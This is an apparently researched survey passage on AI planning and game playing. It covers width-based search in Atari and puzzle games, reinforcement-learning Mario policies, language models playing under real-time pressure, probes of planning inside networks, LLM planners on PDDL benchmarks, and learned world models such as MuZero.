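| Square 1, key | Discards it, as both values have occurred before | Keeps it, as the pair is new |
| Square 0, key (goal) | Never reaches it | Reaches the goal |

The width of a problem measures how many facts the search has to consider together. Formally, it is the smallest number i for which there is a chain of sets t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, each with at most i facts, that meets three conditions:

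- The facts in t₀ hold in the start state.
- Adding one action to any shortest plan for one set can produce a shortest plan for the next.
- Any shortest plan for the last set is also a shortest plan for the goal.

The corridor has width 2. One suitable chain is square 0, square 1, the key, square 1 with the key, and square 0 with the key. Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that IW(i) finds a shortest plan for any problem of width i or less. The number of states IW(i) keeps grows at most with the i-th power of the number of facts, while the number of possible states can grow exponentially.

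Putting one particular block on another has a width of at most 2, however many blocks there are. Many other benchmark problems also have low width. In *Classical Planning with Simulators* (2015), Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner report results for 37,921 problems from 37 planning domains. IW(1) solved 37% of them and IW(2) a further 51.3%. IW solved 34,627 overall, almost as many as the 34,849 solved by a search using HSP's estimate, which requires the operators. Ordinary breadth-first search solved only 9,010.

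Each of these problems had a single goal, because the researchers had split up any problem with several. Splitting them removes much of the difficulty. Building a whole tower of blocks involves several goals, and no fixed width is enough for towers of every size. Planners based on IW usually work on such goals one at a time, which succeeds only if the goals are in a suitable order.

There is also no quick way to find a problem's width in general, so the practical test for a new game is to run the search. Nguyen (2026) proved in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* that it can be NP-hard to tell whether the width is 1 or grows in proportion to the number of facts, even when the only shortest plan is known.

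### Atari games, using the console's memory

The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, in an emulator. The emulator returns the next state and any points scored, but it provides no operators and no goal. Lipovetzky and colleagues used the console's 128 bytes of memory as the variables. Each byte has 256 possible values, and the player has 18 actions, so IW(1) generates at most 128 × 256 × 18 = 589,824 states. The limit for IW(2) is (128 × 256)² × 18, or about 19 billion. In early tests, IW(2) couldn't search far enough ahead to compete.

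Because the games have no stated goal, the program looked for the path that earned the most points, counting later points slightly less. It took the first action on that path and then searched again. The comparison method was UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search. Both methods could simulate up to 150,000 frames for each decision.

IW(1) scored higher than UCT in 31 of 54 games and lower in 19. It usually looked 6 to 22 seconds ahead, while breadth-first search without the novelty test reached only about a third of a second. But IW(1) was far too slow for live play, because it took about 29 seconds on average to choose each action, and each action lasted a twelfth of a second.

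In Freeway, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a ten-lane road. IW(1) averaged 31 points and UCT none. The chicken must move up for at least 240 frames to cross, but UCT explores by choosing random actions, which move the chicken down as often as up. After 300 random actions, the chicken is typically only about 14 steps from where it began. IW(1) does better because each new height gives some part of memory a new value, so the search keeps states in which the chicken has got further.

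Both methods scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores underground rooms full of traps. Points are rare and take a long time to reach, and most actions lose the player a life without immediate penalty. A variant of the search averaged 540 points and once reached 2,500. It alternated between two queues, as LAMA does, one favouring new states and the other high scores. It also kept every state, so it could return to those that IW(1) would have discarded.

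### Unfamiliar games and puzzles

The General Video Game AI competition tests programs on games they may not have seen before. The organisers write each game in a compact language but give the programs only a simulator. The programs must choose each action within 40 milliseconds. Unlike the Atari games in the emulator, many of these games involve chance.

Geffner and Geffner (2015), in *Width-Based Planning for General Video-Game Playing*, tested IW on 30 of the games. Their variables recorded the types of object in each grid cell and the direction the player's character was facing. A grid of 100 cells with 10 types of object has at most 1,800 such facts. To deal with randomness, the program first simulated each available action 10 times and ruled out those that killed the character more often than the safest one did. It then searched as if the first simulated outcome of an action were the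 only possible one.

Each program played every game 25 times. The table shows the number of wins.

| Games | Time per action | Breadth-first search | Monte Carlo tree search | IW(1) | IW(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 games (500 attempts) | 40 milliseconds | 209 | 157 | 249 | – |
| First 20 games (500 attempts) | 1 second | 221 | 185 | 374 | – |
| 10 puzzle games (250 attempts) | 40 milliseconds | 48 | 49 | 45 | 46 |
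| 10 puzzle games (250 attempts) | 1 second | 49 | 60 | 44 | 81 |

The Monte Carlo program was a basic example from the organisers, so beating it doesn't show that IW(1) is the best available method. The comparison between IW(1) and IW(2) is more informative. In the puzzles, extra time didn't help IW(1), which kept discarding states it needed. In Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and often has to return to a square after moving a box. As in the corridor, the combination of the square and the box's position may be new even though the square isn't. A version that considered only pairs involving the player's character won 100 of the 250 puzzle attempts with one second per action, because it could search deeper than IW(2).

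The choice of variables can also make the novelty test discard useful moves. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) added the test to Monte Carlo tree search but made an exception for slow characters, who can move without reaching a new cell. Mario would have the same problem, because he accelerates slowly from rest. If the variables recorded only which tile he was in, IW(1) could discard his first steps before he reached a new one. It would need finer positions and his speed, or the longer actions that the Atari planners use.

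### From memory to pixels

In *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018) used the Atari's screen instead of its memory, because human players cannot see the memory. They divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each. They also recorded how far apart pairs of colours were, both on the same screen and between successive screens, which captures some movement. This produced 20,598,848 yes-or-no features.

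With only half a second per decision, a breadth-first search runs out of time while it is still close to the start. Bandres and colleagues therefore developed Rollout IW(1), which follows one random path at a time until it finds nothing new, then starts again from the game's current state. It also counts a feature as new if the path reaches it in fewer actions than any earlier path did.

With half a second per decision, the original IW(1) matched or beat a human player's score in 7 of 49 games. The best version of Rollout IW(1), which also had a heavy penalty for dying, did so in 25 games, and in 37 when given 32 seconds. DQN, DeepMind's program that learned to play from pixels by reinforcement learning, reached the human score in 23. Real-time play would have required a decision every quarter of a second, which is why the paper's title includes the word "almost".

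People had designed those 20 million features for Atari games. In *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations*, Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander (2021) replaced them with 4,500 learned features. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and tries to rebuild the image from it. The code was a list of yes-or-no values, which Rollout IW(1) used to test for novelty.

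With the learned features, the planner had the best score of the three width-based programs in 39 of 55 games. Dittadi and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each game on 15,000 frames, which they had collected by running the earlier planner. The training data therefore included few frames from areas that planner rarely reached, and the new program scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The learned features also aren't STRIPS operators, because they don't specify what an action requires or changes, and the emulator still had to supply every next state.

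### Learning which actions to try

IW doesn't improve with practice. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (Junyent, Jonsson and Gómez, 2019) added a learned policy that chose which actions to try in each rollout. After each search, the policy network learned to favour the best action the search had found. The planner also used the network's last hidden layer as its features.

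In a corridor with a key and a door, those features reduced the width from 2 to 1. After training, the planner found the whole route in a single search in all five runs. The network had learned features that could distinguish a square on the way out from the same square on the way back, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

In Freeway, the planner averaged 29.7 points while searching only 100 states per decision. But it reached this level after 40 million emulator steps, so it could no longer play a new game well from the start. It still scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge because the policy had no successful attempts to learn from.

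Later work made the value of learned features less clear. *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that took its features directly from the brightness of each pixel in a reduced image. The planner also learned to estimate how many points would follow the end of a search. It outperformed earlier width-based planners that learned a policy, especially in games with many actions or few meaningful rewards.

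### Searching at two levels

The 2021 paper with the corridor example describes a way to solve some problems of width 2 with less computation. A high-level search tracks whether the player has the key, and a low-level search tracks position. When the player picks up the key, the low-level search starts again with an empty record, so every square counts as new. Two searches of width 1 then solve the corridor.

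The planner has to discover that the key belongs at the high level. It looks at states that IW(1) discarded and checks which variables had changed just before. After the player picks up the key, the next step leads to a square the search has already visited, so IW(1) discards the resulting state. The key variable had just changed, which makes it a good candidate for the high level.

On 302 single-goal blocks-world problems, each with a limit of 10,000 states, IW(1) solved 37.4%, IW(2) solved 79.5%, and the two-level search solved 96.4%. In a logistics domain, however, IW(2) solved every problem, while the two-level search solved only 28.5%.

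Junyent and colleagues' Atari planner used a coarse version of the screen at the high level, and a learned policy and its features at the low level. It averaged 5,276 points in Montezuma's Revenge. They describe this as the first positive score for a width-based planner in the game, but the table shows that Rollout IW(1) scored points in it in 2018.

| Program | Search per decision | Freeway | Montezuma's Revenge |
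|---|---|---|---|
| IW(1), memory | Up to 150,000 frames | 31 | 0 |
| IW(1), pixels | 0.5 seconds | 0.6 | 0 |
| IW(1), pixels | 32 seconds | 25 | 0 |
| Rollout IW(1), penalty for dying | 0.5 seconds | 2.0 | 100 |
| Rollout IW(1), penalty for dying | 32 seconds | 11.2 | 1,620 |
| Rollout IW(1), autoencoder | 0.5 seconds | 5.3 | 0 |
| Learned policy, one level | 100 states | 29.7 | 0 |
| Learned policy, two levels | 100 states | Not tested | 5,276 |
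| Human player | None | 29.6 | 4,367 |

### Width-based search in 2025 and 2026

Games with few rewards are still difficult for width-based planners. In Adventure, another Atari game, the player gets no reward until the end, when the stolen chalice is back in the golden castle. Mehta (2026), in *Sketches and IW(1) exploration in Atari Games*, therefore gave the planner rules that set intermediate goals, such as getting a key before trying to open a gate. IW(1) then searched for a way to reach each goal. This makes the search more manageable, but a person has to write the rules for each game, much as Bojarski and Congdon supplied knowledge about Mario in REALM.

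Other researchers have used IW outside games. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) uses it to find several plans that behave differently, and notes that there have been very few attempts to support planning with simulators. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) uses it to look ahead for learned policies in classical planning. To reduce computation on large problems, the paper loosens the definition of novelty and gives up IW's guarantee of finding a plan.

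Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, applied the idea to language models that explore several lines of reasoning. They first measured the width of the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The width averaged 1.74, and the novelty test could discard 88.2% of the states. In their planner, the language model predicts each next state and judges whether it is new. The planner therefore needs no simulator, but its search depends on predictions that may be wrong.

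### What the simulator supplied

The same test for novelty worked on logistics problems, arcade games and grid puzzles, with different variables and a score in place of a goal. But almost all the game results depended on a simulator that someone else had provided. In the 2015 Atari tests, the planner could examine about 42 minutes of simulated play before choosing its action for the next twelfth of a second. It could also return to an earlier state and try something else. Dittadi and colleagues say the scores can't be compared directly with human scores because people have no simulator.

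The lack of operators matters even in the blocks world. Geffner and Geffner point out that rewarding a planner for each finished part of a tower doesn't make the task easier, because the planner still has to work out that it must build from the bottom up. FF and LAMA can infer that order from the operators. A planner with only a simulator has to find it by trial and error, and Geffner and Geffner present this as an open challenge.

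## How do learned systems play and plan without an explicit planner?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses which buttons to press without searching ahead. It trains by playing the game, often for millions of steps, but after training it can play without a simulator. Language models also learn from data, but many of them reason at length before each answer, so their replies may come too late to keep Mario alive.

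### Training a Mario policy from pixels

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a small network of a common type. It handles each moment of play as follows:

1. A program shrinks the screen to a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels and stacks it with the previous three, which makes 7,056 numbers. The stack shows how fast things are moving.
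2. Four convolutional layers, which look for small patterns across the image, reduce these to 288 numbers.
3. A layer with memory combines the 288 numbers with what it has kept from earlier steps.
4. The network produces a probability for each of 14 button combinations, along with a value estimate, which predicts the total reward still to come.

The usual reward gives Mario points for moving right. The gym-super-mario-bros package gives one point for each pixel, subtracts points as the clock runs down, and subtracts 15 if he dies. Whoever writes this reward supplies the knowledge that the goal lies to the right, which Baumgarten also put into the A* program.

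At first the network presses buttons more or less at random. Training then compares what happened after each action with what the network expected:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the value estimates before and after the action, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network predicts 40 points from Mario's current position. If he jumps, gains 12 points and lands where the network predicts 45 more, A is about 16.6, and training makes that jump more likely in similar situations. If he falls into a gap instead, A is −15 − 40 = −55, and the jump becomes less likely.

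Training also corrects the value estimates. After many falls, the network assigns a low value to the moment before a fall, then to the moment before that, and eventually to approaching the edge too fast, a danger that FF's estimate misses.

Nearly all the computation goes into this practice. With the layer sizes that Pathak and colleagues give, the network has about 590,000 adjustable weights, and choosing an action takes about 2.6 million multiplications. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second would take less than 3 milliseconds, and Infinite Mario Bros. allows 40 milliseconds for each action.

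### Curiosity as the only reward

Pathak and colleagues tested how far Mario would get without any reward from the game. Instead, they rewarded the policy for reaching situations it couldn't predict. One extra network infers from two successive states which action came between them, so it learns to represent the things that Mario's actions affect. A second network uses that representation to predict the next state, and its error is the reward. This second network is a small world model, but the policy never uses it to look ahead.

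The policy learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge or kill enemies, although it received no reward for either. Mario sees less of the game when he dies, so rewarding curiosity also favors keeping him alive. He rarely got past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because crossing it required a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. A search with a simulator can find such a sequence when Mario reaches the pit, but a policy has to perform it by chance before it can learn from it.

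Pathak and colleagues also tested the policy on two levels not used in its training. The table shows the average distance Mario covered on these levels. On Level 1, the average was 711.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, longer | 456 (3.5 million) | 42 (5 million) |

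Level 3 looks like Level 1, with a daytime sky, while Level 2 is dark. The policy was almost useless on Level 2 at first, but after practising there it beat a policy that had trained for longer but only on Level 2. On Level 3, more practice made it worse. It kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, found nothing new, and gradually lost its skills.

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a curious Mario policy for about 100 times as long. In their largest experiment, which ran 2,048 copies of the game at once, it reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each round of training can change the policy. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises

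min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the policy gains nothing from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one round.

Burda and colleagues also found that skills transferred less well to a level with a different colour scheme. They say the dark level is 1-3, whereas Pathak and colleagues say it is the second level, so the levels are probably mislabelled in one of the papers. Either way, both policies depended partly on what the levels looked like.

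Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works in such games because designers arrange levels to lead players from one new thing to the next. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (Ponnock and Ho, 2026) tested a related idea in a simplified version of World 1-1 with discrete steps. Programs learned fastest when the parts of the level came in Nintendo's order, and no random order did as well on all three measures. The best method, which learned from the results of complete attempts, won 94.9% of the time, while DQN won 76.4%.

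### Unseen levels and unseen games

A policy that wins one level may have memorised it. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) say it remains unclear whether any program can reliably win new Mario levels in real time without a simulator. They trained PPO policies on 100 to 50,000 generated levels, then tested them on 1,000 others.

Every policy earned 1 point for each new stretch of 16 tiles and 5 for finishing the level. The "runner" earned only these points, while the "killer" also earned points for enemies and the "collector" for coins, mushrooms and fire flowers. The table shows the percentage of new levels each policy won.

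| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

Training on more levels clearly helped, though the killer policy got worse at 50,000 levels. Arimura and colleagues suggest this happened because total training time stayed the same, so each policy practised each level less often.

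The percentages make the policies look more reliable than they are, because a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. A policy with a 10% chance on every level would win about 65% of them under this rule. The runner's average success rate per attempt could therefore be between about 10% and 65%. Baumgarten's A* program did better in 2009, but it had a simulator, and its levels were probably easier.

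To change the goal in this experiment, Arimura and colleagues had to train another policy, the collector, whereas a PDDL planner needs only a new line in the problem file. After training on 50,000 levels, the runner picked up 25% of the coins and the collector 85%.

New levels of a game keep the same buttons and physics, so success on them doesn't show that a policy can play a different game, where the actions and goals may also change (Luo, Li and colleagues, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). One approach to this harder problem is to imitate people playing many games. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a network trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, including 2D platformers. On games outside its training set, the network completed up to 52% more tasks than networks trained from scratch.

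SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, also follows instructions. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), it is a version of the Gemini language model that sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It has no access to the game's internal state. Its training had three main parts:

- Recordings of people playing, with written instructions. In some sessions one person gave the instructions and another carried them out.
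- A smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor in the games it had trained on and came close to human players, although it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. It also did much better than its predecessor in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. Because it takes instructions in words, a user can change its goal without retraining it.

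Its games are three-dimensional, and its tasks are usually short, so these results don't show how it would do on a Mario level. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) announcement lists long tasks and precise control among the agent's weaknesses. It also says SIMA 2 has a short memory because a longer one would slow its responses. In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius, who helped run the Mario competitions, called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

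### Language models and a clock that keeps running

General language models can play games too. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes agents based on GPT-6 that work out a game's rules from screenshots and improve from one attempt to the next. But many tests pause the game while the model thinks, as *Orak* (2025) did for Super Mario. The pause makes sense because the models in its StarCraft tests averaged between 20 and 99 seconds per step.

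Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how much it helps a model if the game pauses while it thinks. They ran the same tasks with and without the pause in six kinds of game, including the original Super Mario Bros. While a model was thinking, the last buttons it had chosen stayed pressed. The models received a text description of the terrain, enemies and Mario's jump, so they didn't have to interpret images.

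Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons before answering, with Jev, a decision model that scores a list of possible actions. A score of 100 means Mario got 3,200 pixels into a level.

| Model | Median delay in Mario | Game paused | Game running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 25.1 seconds | 48.2 | 6.2 |
| Jev | 1.0 second | 29.3 | 21.8 |

GPT-6.1-sol made the better decisions, but Mario travelled only about 200 pixels when the game kept running while the model answered. The game advanced ten steps a second, so a typical answer arrived 250 steps late. Speeding the game up by half did not change the score, probably because Mario had run into something before most answers arrived.

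Speed alone wasn't enough either. Of the 13 models in the test, the best scored 22.6 on running Mario. Jev's delay is also about 25 times the limit in Infinite Mario Bros.

Other games show the same pattern. In *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark of shooting games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 0.87 when the game waited for its response to 0.34 in the fastest real-time setting. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested ten models that responded in 0.2 to 1.1 seconds, and none did clearly better or worse when the game didn't wait.

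A small network trained on one game can beat a much larger general model. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) describes a network that responded in 29 milliseconds, while a language model with 120 billion parameters took almost 27 seconds per decision. Even with the game slowed down to help the larger models, the small network got 10 kills. GPT-4o-mini survived almost as long but got none.

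Pan and colleagues then had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, write instructions for the fast one, Jev, between games. GPT-6.1-sol first studied Jev's mistakes and tried out corrections in paused games. One instruction was to release the jump button before starting another jump, since holding it down does nothing. Jev then played alone, with the instructions in its prompt. Its Mario score rose only from 21.8 to 25.0, but its average over the six games rose from 13.5 to 24.2. Pan and colleagues discarded a second round of Mario instructions because it scored worse in validation.

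### Reading a plan inside a network

A policy without a planner might still have learned to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Sokoban is a good test because pushing a box into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to think ahead.

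The network learned by reinforcement learning from 250 million steps of play, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. It has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board.

Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave it, and if so in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe took as input only the network's 32 numbers for that square and had just 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than probes given the board instead.

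The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predicted routes became more accurate. The network began to solve more levels with these extra steps at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans well.

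A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels where the network normally took a short route instead of a long one. They altered its internal numbers to mean "never step here" along the short route, and added an arrow pointing down the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route and still solved the level 98.8% of the time. The same method made it push a box the long way round in 80.6% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% of the time for the player's route and 4.1% for the box's.

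*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's connections represent how each move changes a position, and they extend a planned route one square at a time. When the route reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The network therefore learned something like the effects in a STRIPS operator, along with a way to search with them, but only for this one game.

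Changing the Sokoban network's internal plan had the effects that Bush and colleagues predicted, which is strong evidence of planning. Mario policies may not plan in the same way, because the Sokoban network received a grid of symbols, its internal layout matched the board square for square, and nothing moved unless the player did. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

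### Language models on blocks-world problems

Language models used to be poor planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 tasks, of which GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. In the updated version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than either of two symbolic planners. LAMA solved 204, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234.

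Each model received the PDDL files and had to write a complete plan without using other software. A separate program checked every plan. The tasks came from eight domains and were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Some blocks-world tasks had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 moves.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string to remove any hints from words such as "stack". This does not affect the planners' results, because planners never use the meaning of a name.

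| Program | All tasks (of 360) | All, disguised | Blocks world (of 45) | Blocks world, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

Most models did worse without meaningful names, but the best ones did only slightly worse. In the blocks world, both versions of Gemini beat LAMA even with disguised names. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the blocks world from the structure of its actions, and may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But it never recognised four of the other domains, and in those it solved only 7 fewer tasks with disguised names than the 141 it had solved with meaningful ones.

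In the blocks world, it often used a simple method, unstacking everything and rebuilding, so its success there is weak evidence about its ability to search. The planners still did clearly better in some other domains. In Rovers, for example, where vehicles collect and transmit data, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

The planners also use far less computing power. They ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and when they found a plan, they usually found it in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. On disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed tokens (pieces of words) on reasoning. The models in this test are older than GPT-6.1-sol, so newer models may well do better.

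A language model can save some of this effort by writing a program that solves every problem in a domain. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write such programs, which solved more competition problems than PDDL planners did with the same time and memory. The models sometimes did better when the names in the problems were meaningless.

The results show that a learned system can replace the planner's search. But all these models start with the same PDDL files as LAMA, and nobody has produced PDDL files that cover the whole Mario game.

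### Sutton's argument and Geffner's

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a program helps at first, but general methods do better in the long run because they can use more computing as it gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

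Sutton's essay names learning and search as two general methods that keep improving with more computation. Planners use search, so his argument counts against the operators that people write for them, and against the penalties and formulas that Baumgarten tuned for Mario, but not against planners themselves.

Hector Geffner, who helped develop HSP and width-based search, had set out a different view a year earlier in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*. Geffner divides AI programs into learners and solvers. A learner, such as a Mario policy, responds quickly but needs a lot of training and is limited to the tasks it trained on. A solver, such as LAMA, can handle a new problem without training, but it needs a model and time to compute a solution. Geffner compares learners to fast, intuitive thinking in people and solvers to slow, deliberate thinking, and argues that general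 intelligence requires both. The game-playing program AlphaZero combines the two by training a network on examples from its search and using the network to guide the search.

The Mario results support part of each argument. Policies played new levels much better when Arimura and colleagues trained them on more levels, without adding any knowledge about the game, as Sutton would predict. But a policy trained to run still couldn't collect coins on request, which is the inflexibility Geffner describes.

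Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit neatly into Geffner's division. It is a learned system, yet it can read an unfamiliar PDDL file and solve the problem without further training, as a solver does. This favours Sutton's view of where such abilities can come from. But a model that reasons for 25 seconds is too slow to control a jump, so playing the game still requires something faster. Pan and colleagues paired a slow model with a fast one, which is the division of labour Geffner recommends, except that both models were learned.

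## Can a planner search inside a neural world model?

Baumgarten's Mario program and the width-based Atari planners searched in a ready-made copy of the game. A neural network can replace that copy if it learns from recorded play what each action leads to. Search in such networks has worked very well in some games. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero set new records on Atari without being given the rules. But planners with only a learned model and a picture of the goal are reliable mainly when the goal is near, and a 2026 attempt at Super Mario Bros. got stuck at the first major obstacle.

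### An encoder, a predictor and a score

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a fairly simple system of this kind. It has three parts:

- The encoder is a network that turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into a vector of 192 numbers, called a latent state.
- The predictor is a second network. Given a latent state and the next five actions, it returns the latent state it expects five frames later.
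- The score is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. A lower score is better.

The predictor can take its own output as input, so from one real frame it can predict many steps ahead.

Both networks learn together from recordings of frames and actions, without any rewards. Training reduces the gap between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the real frame. With this objective alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every frame the same vector, which would be useless. Maes and colleagues therefore added a second term that makes the vectors spread out in a bell curve. The system doesn't have to redraw the image. When they added that requirement during training, success on one task fell from 96% to 86%, perhaps because the system used capacity on visual details that don't matter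 for control.

For a planner, the predictor is a simulator that makes mistakes. Like the game's own simulator, it gives FF no operators to work with, and the 192 numbers have no names. (Some systems learn named facts from images instead.)

### Finding a plan by sampling

LeWorldModel's planner uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and moves towards the best ones. In Push-T, a task in which a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, it works like this:

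1. Encode the current frame and the goal image.
2. Sample 300 sequences of 25 actions from a bell curve.
3. Run each sequence through the predictor, which takes five predictions, and compute its score.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores.
5. Set the centre and width of the bell curve to the mean and spread of those 30, and sample 300 new sequences from it.
6. After 30 rounds, use the mean as the plan.
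7. Carry out all 25 actions, look at the new frame and plan again.

Many other planners carry out only the first action before they plan again, which corrects mistakes quickly but requires much more computation.

One plan requires 9,000 sequences and 45,000 predictions, which take slightly less than a second. In Infinite Mario Bros., 25 actions last exactly a second. The planner could therefore barely keep up, and it would have to plan each second of play during the previous second, starting from a prediction of where Mario will be.

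On Push-T, LeWorldModel reached 96% of its goals. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder trained on about 124 million images, reached 92%, and PLDM, an earlier system that also learns its own encoder, reached 78%. Because the model is a neural network, a planner can also use calculus to work out how a small change to each action would affect the score. The best of three such methods reached 84% with LeWorldModel, compared with 96% for sampling.

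A user can change the task by supplying a different goal image, without retraining either network. This is almost as convenient as editing the goal in a PDDL file. But some goals are awkward to state as an image. "Collect every coin" doesn't correspond to a single image, since Mario could finish in many places.

### Searching during play, and practising beforehand

People use world models in two ways, and it is easy to mistake results from one for evidence about the other. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) calls them decision-time planning and background planning. In decision-time planning, the program searches the model whenever it needs an action, as LeWorldModel's planner does. In background planning, the model generates simulated play, a policy trains on it, and the policy then plays without the model.

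Researchers have used world models both to search for actions and to train policies. According to *LaLa-World* (2026), Danijar Hafner and colleagues' PlaNet searched with the cross-entropy method in 2019, and their Dreamer trained a policy on imagined play a year later. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses one type of model to plan in Flappy Bird and to train a policy for the Atari game Boxing.

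MuZero belongs mainly to the first group. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) trains it to predict, from a hidden state, the reward for an action, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (how promising each possible next action is). MuZero doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like, so its hidden state can leave out details that don't affect the score.

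Before each decision, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search inside this model. It uses the predicted policy to prioritize actions and the predicted value to judge positions, instead of the random play used in the Mario version. It runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari games and 800 per move in board games. As in AlphaZero, training then moves the policy towards the search results, and the next search uses the improved policy.

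In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which had the rules. On 57 Atari games, it beat R2D2, the previous record holder and a program that doesn't plan, in 42. Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. As *JEDI* (2026) describes it, the scale uses the agent's score, a random policy's score and a human's:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

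MuZero's median was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%, though a few very high scores can raise a mean. But it trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. Later work has focused on scoring well with less training data.

| Program | Training frames per game | Equivalent play | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 4,999% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 2,169% |
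| DreamerV3 | 10 million | 46 hours | 374% |
| DreamerV3 | 400,000 | 1.9 hours | 125% |

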